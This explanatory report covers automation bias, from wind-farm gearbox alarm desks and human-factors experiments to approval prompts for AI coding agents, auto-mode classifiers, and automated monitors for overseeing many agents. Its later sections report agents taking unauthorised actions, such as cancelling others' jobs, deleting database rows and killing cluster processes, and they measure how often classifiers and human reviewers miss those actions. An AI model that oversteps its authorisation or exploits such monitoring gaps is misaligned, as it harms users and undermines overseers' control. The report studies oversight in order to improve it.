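If crews don't have time to check every gearbox that scored below the threshold, they can check a larger share of those that scored just below it. The desk then has to correct for the uneven checking. If crews check half of the gearboxes just below the threshold and one in 20 of the rest, each fault found in the first group counts as two and each fault in the second counts as 20. Adding up the faults without these weights would undercount damage that leaves the score low, and make the model look better at detecting it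 than it is.

### Using test alarms

A test alarm can show whether operators heed alarms without requiring an inspection. The monitoring team can replay sensor data recorded before a known gearbox failure, label it as coming from a healthy turbine, and see whether the operator decides to act. The system must tell the operator that the alarm was a test before anyone books a boat. Operators should know that tests take place, but not when.

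Test alarms would supply evidence that industry often lacks. According to Atkinson, safety studies in process plants often assume, without real justification, that operators fail to respond to one alarm in ten. By the formula for dismissed alarms, operators would have to respond to 29 test alarms without a failure to show that their failure rate is below one in ten. If they respond to 24 out of 30, the estimated response rate is 80%, with a plausible range of about 61% to 92%.

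A sample like that can reveal a serious problem across the desk, but it can't show a slight decline or how individual operators rank. The desk would need about 120 tests on quiet days and another 120 on busy days to have a good chance of detecting that operators catch 85% of test alarms on quiet days but only 70% on busy ones. That is almost half as many tests as real alarms at setting B, enough to add noticeably to the workload and change what operators expect from an alarm.

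Replayed failures also tend to be clear cases, because somebody had to identify the fault to save the data. Operators who catch all of them may still dismiss a real alarm with a weaker signal. The desk should therefore include data from early in a fault's development. It should also replay some false alarms, so that operators can't pass by acting on every alarm.

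## Keeping people checking when alarms are usually right

With most false alarms gone, 73% of gearbox alarms at setting C are true. Operators who have learned this will reasonably check less, both when an alarm sounds and when none does. This automation bias leads them to follow wrong alarms (errors of commission) and to miss faults because no alarm came (errors of omission).

On a fleet, omission costs far more than acting on false alarms. In a year at setting C, false alarms waste at most €74,000 on inspections, while missed faults cost €10 million. Operators also see no alarm from any of the 10,000 gearboxes on about two days in three.

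### What people miss when the aid is silent

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on these errors in 1999. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes it in full. Eighty students worked on a simple flight simulation, following a target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction six times. Participants knew that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right.

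| Average per participant | With aid | Without aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed when the aid was silent (of 6) | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed (of 6) | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the other events (of 88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses overall (of 100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

People with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while people without it missed 3% of the same events. They also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. (The NASA report gives their accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, but its own counts make it 59%.)

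The last row shows that the aid made people better at the job as a whole, so taking it away would have been a mistake. The 3% also makes unaided work look safer than it was. Students without the aid gave the right response to only 82% of the 88 ordinary events. They did so much better on the six critical events partly because the researchers counted any response to those, right or wrong, as noticing the event.

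The students didn't overrate the aid either. It announced 94% of events, and they guessed that it announced 81%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, which suggests that people can stop looking without believing that the aid is especially good. Alberdi (2009) warns that the word "over-reliance" can mislead for this reason. It makes a missed fault sound like the result of a bad attitude that training will cure, when training and new procedures don't address all the causes. An operator with ten alarms to clear may not have formed any opinion about the gearboxes that haven't raised one.

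Pilots also act on false alarms. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Before the flight, the researchers reminded the pilots of five other signs of fire they could check. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway, then wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

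People can also miss more of an aid's failures when its reliability stays constant. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people do several flight tasks at once, including watching an automated engine monitor and stepping in when it failed. The monitor's reliability stayed constant for some participants and kept changing for others. Participants with constant reliability caught about 33% of the monitor's failures, compared with 82% for those with changing reliability, and the difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the monitor was the only task, people caught its failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability changed.

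A fleet model that performs the same way for months resembles the steady monitor. A desk should not make its model erratic to keep operators alert, so the single-task result is more useful. It suggests that people fail to watch a reliable system mainly because they have other things to do, although the participants watched one system rather than 10,000.

In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and novices make these errors, that teams make them as well as individuals, and that practice and instructions don't prevent them. Experience may still reduce the effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists a supposed AI rating for each image. The least experienced were right on 80% of images when the rating was correct and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and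 46% for the most experienced. But Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors, so a desk can't count on its senior analysts to notice what the model misses.

### How rarity affects checking

Operators who do look may still miss a fault because they so rarely find one. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), where people looked for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage X-rays. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and say "nothing there" more readily.

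At setting A, 4.7% of alarms are real, which falls between the second and third of those conditions. If the same miss rates applied, operators who opened every alarm would still dismiss about 29 to 54 of the 180 real faults in a year. That probably overstates the problem, because the searchers answered within seconds, whereas an analyst can spend half an hour on a vibration trend and ask a colleague. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely vanished in a similar task when people could correct their last answer, which suggests that many of the misses were hasty key presses. Later experiments with harder images still found many misses.

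Most omission errors on a fleet involve gearboxes nobody looks at, and the effect has little to do with those. It matters more if a desk asks operators to check gearboxes with no alarm by hand, because about 15 in 10,000 of these have a hidden fault at any time at setting B, a far lower share than in any of the search experiments. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people search better when targets became rare again. This is another reason to use the test alarms described in the previous section.

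### Whether explanations make people check or agree

Current AI tools can write a paragraph explaining why they raised an alarm, but most experiments suggest that an operator who reads it won't reliably spot a bad alarm.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, and the other group scored 85%. All 44 had taken 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The trial shows that fluent but wrong advice can mislead people who have been taught to look for errors. It had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed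 advice is worse than none.

Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They showed 457 clinicians cases of breathing failure, some with predictions from a deliberately biased model. The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding images that highlighted what the model had relied on, which should have exposed the bias, reduced the loss only to 9.1 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

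The main evidence on the other side is *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023). Participants solved mazes with an AI's help, and they followed fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer quick to check. The results on both sides are consistent if explanations help by reducing the effort of checking. A highlighted path through a maze is easy to check, while a highlighted patch on an X-ray still needs a radiologist's judgement.

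Evidence on AI-written summaries of industrial alarms is much thinner. Yu and colleagues report faster recovery with their alarm filter, which adds such summaries, but it's unclear from this result whether engineers checked more or simply agreed faster. Summaries call for caution because they can seem like a second opinion without adding any evidence. For example, if a loose cable raises the reading on a gearbox, a summary written from the same reading may describe "elevated bearing temperature consistent with early wear". A more useful summary would report something the operator can confirm at a glance, such as no change at the sensor on the other side of the bearing.

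### What the remedies achieve and what they cost

Showing operators the raw data is the easiest remedy, but it is weak on its own. Skitka's students had the correct gauges in front of them. In experiments by Manzey and colleagues, participants whose alarms were 90% correct mostly skipped even an eight-second check. Access to the data helps people who already doubt an alarm, but they have little reason to doubt one that is usually right.

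Telling people to verify is not much better. In a second experiment, Skitka gave 144 students, working alone or in pairs, one of three kinds of training on the same flight simulation. The average number of wrong instructions they followed, out of six, was:

| Training | Wrong instructions followed |
|---|---|
| Told that they could verify the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| Told that they must verify them | 3.31 |
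| Told about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them | 2.59 |

Only the third group did significantly better than the others. Half of all participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, which had no effect. Adding a second person had no effect either, though the co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to solve and may have been as distracted as the pilot. With about 32 crews in each training group, small benefits could have gone undetected. People missed an average of 1.85 out of six events when the aid was silent, and no remedy reduced that number. An hour's briefing on automation bias is therefore worth giving, but on a fleet it addresses only the €74,000 problem, not the €10 million problem of events missed when the aid is silent.

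Letting people experience failures in training seems to work better than describing them. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 participants use an aid to diagnose faults in a simulated process plant. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked significantly more of the information needed to verify its diagnoses, though still not all of it. A monitoring desk could give each operator half a day with replayed cases in which the model was wrong, including some where it failed to raise an alarm. The effect probably fades, but the study doesn't establish how quickly.

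Asking operators for their own judgement before showing them the AI's has the best evidence for changing their behaviour, though not always for the better. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people think first, such as having them answer before seeing the AI's answer. With these designs, people followed fewer wrong suggestions, but they liked them least. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea with veterinary radiologists. Those who committed to an answer first agreed less with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it.

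An operator at a fleet desk already knows the model found something, because the gearbox is on the alarm list. The desk can still hide the score and the suspected fault until the operator has looked at the signal and written a line about it. If this takes five minutes per alarm, it adds 42 hours a year at setting B and about 320 at setting A. The extra step makes most sense where mistakes are expensive, such as before a special boat trip.

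Less evidence supports rotating staff. Attention to the steady monitor had already declined after about 20 minutes, so swapping desks every shift or every month would come far too late. Protected time for checking looks more promising, because people watched well when they had nothing else to do. For one hour in an eight-hour shift, an operator could check gearboxes that haven't raised an alarm while someone else takes the alarms. Nobody seems to have tested this on a fleet.

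The last remedy is to have operators practice without the aid. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues discuss adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between the machine and the person as conditions change, in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*. In a later experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) returned an automated engine-monitoring task to participants for ten minutes in the middle of a 90-minute session. After the automation resumed, these participants noticed more of its failures than people who had never had the task returned to them.

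Practice may also protect skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. But an analyst who only confirms the model's findings could plausibly lose the ability to find faults without it.

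In an hour a week, an operator could check 12 gearboxes for five minutes each with the model's output hidden. With 15 hidden faults in 10,000 gearboxes, the operator would come across about one a year, and it might not show up in the data. The desk should therefore mix in replayed faults, because otherwise operators will mostly learn to expect no faults.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

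The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Article 14 requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes enabling those people to stay aware of the tendency, understand the system's limits, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires companies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article limits how many assets one person may oversee.

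Amendments in July 2026 left Article 14 unchanged but altered which systems it covers and when it applies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from August 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Where the AI is a safety component | Does Article 14 apply? | From |
|---|---|---|
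| Supply of electricity, gas, heating or water; road traffic; critical digital infrastructure | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Products such as lifts and pressure equipment, if they need an outside safety assessment | Yes, unless product law gives equal protection | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery that needs an outside safety assessment | Indirectly, through machinery law | 2 August 2028 |
| Trains and aircraft | Indirectly, through rail and aviation law | Depends on those laws |

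Machinery used to be in the same group as lifts. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission now has to write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation instead, and that these must apply by August 2028.

None of this covers the gearbox model unless the model is a "safety component". The amended definition includes components intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, and components whose failure would endanger them. It excludes AI used only for purposes such as performance, efficiency or convenience. A model meant to stop a gearbox from catching fire probably qualifies and one meant to make repairs cheaper probably doesn't, but many fleet models serve both purposes.

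According to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines list detecting abnormal behaviour and monitoring maintenance needs as examples of safety functions. That would cover a lot of fleet monitoring, but the draft predates amendments that narrowed the definition. Cuatrecasas, a Spanish law firm, notes that under the draft, human involvement doesn't prevent a system from being high-risk, so a company couldn't avoid the rules by leaving the final decision to a person.

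If a supplier has already put a model on the market when the rules start to apply, the rules cover it only after its design changes significantly. The recital that explains this exemption doesn't mention retraining, which fleet models undergo regularly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

Suppliers also have little guidance on what counts as compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the official standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management.

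A company whose desk falls outside Article 14 still has a weaker duty under Article 4, which covers AI systems in general. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but since July 2026 the law has stated that they needn't guarantee any particular level of understanding.

### Can one person stay aware of thousands of assets?

In a narrow sense, a supplier can counter automation bias even in a large fleet. It can explain the bias in the manual, show the model's record beside each alarm and give the operator a button to reject the alarm. An operator can understand the bias as well with 10,000 gearboxes as with ten. Skitka's results suggest that knowing about it helps with wrong alarms, and at setting C there are only 137 alarms a year to check.

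The same results suggest that awareness does not help operators catch faults that raise no alarm. Whether they catch those faults depends on how many assets they watch. If an operator spent ten seconds a day on each of 10,000 gearboxes, the checks would take 28 hours a day. Spending five minutes on each gearbox just once would take 833 hours, or about half a working year. At Siemens Gamesa's ratio of 77 turbines per expert, an expert could spend five minutes on every turbine's gearbox in less than seven hours, and so could do it every week. Article 14 would word the duty to remain aware the same way for both people, although only the expert would have time to check every gearbox regularly.

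One person can check only a sample of a large fleet. An operator who reviews 12 gearboxes without alarms each week will stay in practice and may notice a kind of fault that the model misses across the fleet. But each gearbox will be reviewed only about once in 16 years, so the company has to find most faults that raise no alarm another way, such as through the yearly service checks described earlier.

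## What people do when AI agents ask for approval

Software developers who use AI coding agents are in much the same position as operators at a fleet desk. A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write code and run commands on a developer's computer, and it asks for permission before certain actions. These requests arrive many times a day and are nearly always harmless, much like a list of mostly false alarms.

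### How a permission prompt works

A coding agent can usually read files freely, but before running a command, it shows the command to the developer, who approves or rejects it. In manual mode, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, asks before it runs commands or changes files. OpenAI's agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do little damage, and asks before taking an action outside it. Developers can approve the action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

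Permission prompts are even less precise than gearbox alarms. A gearbox alarm means that a model found something unusual, but a permission prompt appears because of the type of action, whether or not anything looks wrong. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. In manual mode, 720 of them would have interrupted a person. An automated reviewer rejected 7. If those 7 were the only ones that deserved rejection, about 1% of the prompts were worth stopping for, compared with 4.7% of gearbox alarms at setting A.

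A prompt also holds up the work until somebody answers it, so a developer who is tired of prompts can't leave them unanswered the way an operator can leave alarms. The developer has to click "approve" to get anything done, and the log then shows a quick answer to every prompt, even if nobody read them.

Both companies now offer to have a second model answer the prompts. Anthropic calls this auto mode. The agent can read files and make routine edits without review, and a classifier checks most other actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's requests and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system asks the person to decide. Anthropic made auto mode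 the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and suggests that many do so by reflex. They may, but the approval rate can't show this, just as override rates couldn't show it for doctors. Most prompts are safe, so a developer who rejected every dangerous one could still approve 97%.

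Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task, so they clearly don't approve everything they see. But people reject plans for many reasons besides danger, such as disliking a design. A plan also comes only once, when changing course is easy. The gap between the 39% rejection rate for plans and the 3% rate for prompts shows that people engage more with plans, but it doesn't show how many prompts they should have rejected.

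Many users have arranged not to be asked, which is better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues also found a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff using very broad rules. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that people still see, and the people who find prompts most tiresome probably see the fewest.

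### The planted-command study

Anthropic ran the equivalent of a large set of test alarms to find out whether people notice a dangerous request. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

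The testers rejected it 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode blocked the same commands 937 times (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, which is enough to work out the full table:

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Auto mode allowed** | 6 | 110 |

Human review would have added little to auto mode, as the bottom row shows. Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or 5%. If they had reviewed everything auto mode let through, the combined system would have caught 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

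People also did worse in longer sessions. They blocked about 17% of planted commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. The drop looks like alarm fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through prompts fastest from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or whether it randomized when the planted command appeared.

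Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it explains only a small part of the misses. If testers had kept stopping 17% of the planted commands, as they did early on, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143 and still approved more than 870. Rarity doesn't seem to be enough to explain the misses either, because these testers missed 86% of the planted commands, while people in the visual search experiments missed 30% of the rarest targets.

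The testers had little reason to care what happened to the computer because nothing on it belonged to them, and approving every prompt was the quickest way to finish a paid session. Developers on their own projects have more to lose and are more likely to recognise a file that matters. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and a working developer may answer prompts for months rather than hours. The rate in ordinary use could be well above or below 13.6%. How well the testers could read commands is also unclear. The article calls them professional testers, while a chart caption quoted by Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, calls them developers.

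Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode or the testers stopped in the study's sessions. In Anthropic's earlier test on 10,000 actions by its own employees' agents, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%.

### Why people approve from the start

Developers' own accounts suggest that some never read approval prompts closely. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

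People may be selective about which requests they check closely, rather than careless. In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If the testers had done this, more of them should have noticed a clearly dangerous command. So either people overestimate their own attention, or the artificial setting made the testers unusually lax.

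Checking an agent's code carefully doesn't seem to make developers much more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully checked most or all of the code their agents wrote, not significantly lower than the 67% among the rest. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%). This may be because heavy users hear about more problems and see more prompts, although the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Whatever the reason, warning developers about the risks is unlikely to be enough to make them review actions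 closely.

An experiment with clearer prompts, which described each action in plain language, had much better results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

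The 34 people who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of the seven that went too far. For another 44 people, a model approved eight harmless actions and passed on only the other ten, including all seven that went too far. This raised the share of prompts worth questioning from 39% to 70%, yet these participants allowed slightly more of those seven actions, 46.1%. With groups this small the difference could be chance, but there is no sign of the greater strictness that the alarm experiments might lead one to expect when harmless prompts are removed.

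A third group of 35 people set four rules each in advance, covering spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. When prompted, they approved 67% of the overreach. Some of this group joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison with the other two groups is weaker.

People stopped about 60% of the overreach in Yan's first group and 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. Plain language, the short session and the high share of actions worth stopping may each explain some of the gap. That share was 39%, and it would rarely be anywhere near as high in real work. The two studies also tested different judgements. Approving a dangerous command is nearly always a mistake, but the 88% of Yan's first group who let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight may have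 thought it was a good idea.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. The rate was higher in manual sessions at every severity level.

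These rates are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what gets flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and serious harm occurred in 63 of them. If the monitoring flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones, including every harmful session, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions in each mode or the share flagged, so readers can't rule out that the difference comes from flagging.

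Users also chose which mode to work in. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Users who follow that advice do their riskiest work in manual mode, which would make manual approval look worse. But auto mode might look worse because its sessions can run for hours, giving the agent more chances to do damage. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but randomly assigning users to modes would give much more convincing evidence.

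Anthropic sells Claude Code and wrote the article to explain a change that lets the product run longer without interruption. The company says that team and enterprise customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. Its interpretation of the results should be treated with the same caution as the studies of the TREWS sepsis alarm. Willison, an independent software developer, accepts that constant prompts don't keep people safe, but he points out that auto mode let through 11% of planted commands and asks for more independent confirmation.

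Two outside firms ran tests for Anthropic, but neither measured how people respond to approval prompts. In Apollo Research's simulated attacks, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tested whether malicious content could hijack the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the latest models without auto mode, so the test is weak evidence of how much the classifier helps.

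### Why independent tests found far more misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reported that Claude Code's auto mode missed 81% of unauthorised actions. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 tasks with deliberately vague instructions, such as cancelling "the stale jobs" on a shared computer cluster where some of the jobs belonged to other people. The agent attempted 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and 115 went through. Auto mode's classifier checked 91 of the 142 and missed 64 of them, or 70%. The other 51 went through because auto mode doesn't check those types of action by design. The classifier also blocked 32% of the legitimate actions it checked.

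Anthropic had reported a miss rate of 17%, based on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Ji and colleagues stress that the two figures aren't comparable, because they built their tasks to put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. With only 52 cases, Anthropic's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they leave out oversteps that nobody noticed.

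The type of mistake also differs. Someone who knows commands can recognise a clearly dangerous one from its text, but a command that cancels a colleague's job looks the same as one that cancels the user's own. Telling them apart requires knowing whose job it is and what the user meant. Anthropic found the same weakness in its real cases. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

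In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the 128 tasks in November with newer versions of three agents, including Alibaba's Qwen Code. They then added a sentence to each request stating which items the agent could touch, and resubmitted the recorded actions.

| Agent | Unauthorised actions | Missed in the original run | Missed when resubmitted unchanged | Missed with limits stated |
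|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 54% | 67% | 8% |
| Codex | 84 | 93% | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 80% | 20% |

Readers can't use these percentages to rank the agents, because each checker judged only its own agent's actions. Claude Code's results also varied a lot, with 13, 10 and 16 misses in three runs on the same 24 actions. But the percentages do show that a miss rate depends heavily on the test. Trębacz and colleagues report that an earlier version of the Codex reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped, while the newer one caught 7% here.

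Most of the misses came from missing information. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. Some of these misses are arguably not the checker's fault, since a human assistant might also misunderstand a user who writes "the stale jobs" instead of "my stale jobs". Stating the limits helped and also reduced false blocks, but using a stronger model didn't reliably help. Some of the remaining errors had other causes. In one run, Codex's checker approved 16 actions after rating their authorisation as low, mostly because it judged that the damage would be small or reversible.

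Developers know which jobs are theirs, so their approval could add the most in these vague cases. Neither study asked people to judge the actions the classifiers judged, so nobody knows whether people would catch more. Developers would have to read a routine-looking command closely enough to notice a colleague's name in it.

Stating the limits at the start may be a better use of people's attention. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks with a sentence stating the limits, the agents proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 attempts. This is a best case, because the researchers took the limits from the answer key. A developer writing them from memory would leave some out, and the study didn't test incomplete limits.

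## Dividing the oversight of many agents between people and automated monitors

A company that runs hundreds of agents can't have people read everything the agents do. Scalable oversight is a set of methods for keeping human supervision effective as AI systems do more than people can check directly. One such method works much like a fleet alarm desk. An automated monitor, usually another language model, reads what the agents do and escalates a few cases to a person for a decision.

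OpenAI uses a monitor like this on its own coding agents. In five months it scanned tens of millions of sessions, and about 1,000 of them raised moderate-severity alarms that went to human investigators, according to IT Brief UK, a technology news site. That is about seven a day, fewer than the ten the gearbox desk receives at setting A. Many came from staff deliberately testing the system. OpenAI says the monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported on their own. This is a weak test of its hit rate, since employees can report only what they notice.

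### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

Seven cases a day leave investigators plenty of time for each. If the company lowered the threshold and sent them 700, they would see more of the dangerous cases but have less attention for each. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this trade-off and finds that safety can peak well short of escalating every case. Similarly, Sorkin and Woods found that the best threshold for an alarm system alone isn't the best for the system and its operator together.

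In the model, a program called a guard gives each action a risk score. It allows actions that score below a threshold and sends the rest to a reviewer. The reviewer's reliability r is the chance of stopping a dangerous action, and it depends on ℓ, the number of reviews so far:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action in the first 25 cases. The chance of stopping a dangerous action then falls to 90% at the 30th case and 50% at the 50th, and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards.

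A dangerous action can get through if the guard doesn't escalate it or a tired reviewer approves it. Turan ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which needed a person's approval or should never have run.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
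|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

So many get through even at the best setting because the guard is poor at telling dangerous actions from safe ones in this set.

The peak depends on the order of review because, in the formula, a case can only weaken the reviews that come after it. If the reviewer always took the riskiest cases first, adding low-risk cases would do no harm, and escalating everything would be at least as safe as escalating less. The loss arises because the reviewer takes actions as they arrive, which is hard to avoid when each agent is waiting for an answer. If reviewers can sort their queue by risk, a low threshold does less harm than the table indicates.

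Harmless actions can also use up the reviewer's capacity before a dangerous one arrives. In another simulation with a capacity of 25, the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, and the reviewer approved a malicious action 40% of the time if 50 routine ones came before it. When a guard escalated only 26% of routine actions, the reviewer kept stopping the malicious action until about 100 routine ones came before it. An agent stuck in a loop could cause the same problem by accident.

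### Testing the model on people

Turan presents the peak as a modelling result and proposes a study of real reviewers. All the figures come from the same 125 actions, which Turan chose for their difficulty and labelled alone. The reviewers are simulated, and the fatigue curve is an assumption. The curve doesn't include recovery, so the model can't show how much a break would help.

The least realistic assumption is that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake. In Anthropic's approval study, testers missed about 83% of planted commands even early in a session.

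A proper test would plant a dangerous request after 5, 25, 50 or 100 ordinary ones, with the number chosen at random for each person. The share of people who stop it at each point would show how detection changes with the number of requests already reviewed. Participants should be working on their own projects, and some should get a break before the planted request. Researchers should also vary how many of the other requests are worth stopping, because the alarm experiments showed that low precision can make people ignore alarms even when there are few.

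The best existing data on real reviewers covers months rather than single sessions. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each person's record to 36.8% in the later part. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything.

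This looks like habituation, but the agents' code may have improved, and the study did not measure its quality. Without knowing which approvals were mistakes, nobody can use these data to estimate a reviewer's reliability or capacity.

### What to block, escalate or only log

Some actions need no decision from a reviewer because the company never wants an agent to take them. Claude Code's auto mode has what Anthropic calls hard denies for actions such as sending private code or passwords to an outside site. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Fixed rules aren't subject to fatigue, but they block the occasional legitimate exception.

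Escalating to a person makes most sense when an action is hard to undo and the person has information the monitor lacks. Salerno and colleagues suggest that each request show whether the user could reverse the action, and that irreversible actions require extra confirmation. In one case at Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 units of a computer cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands, and someone who knew what those jobs were for could have judged the request in a minute.

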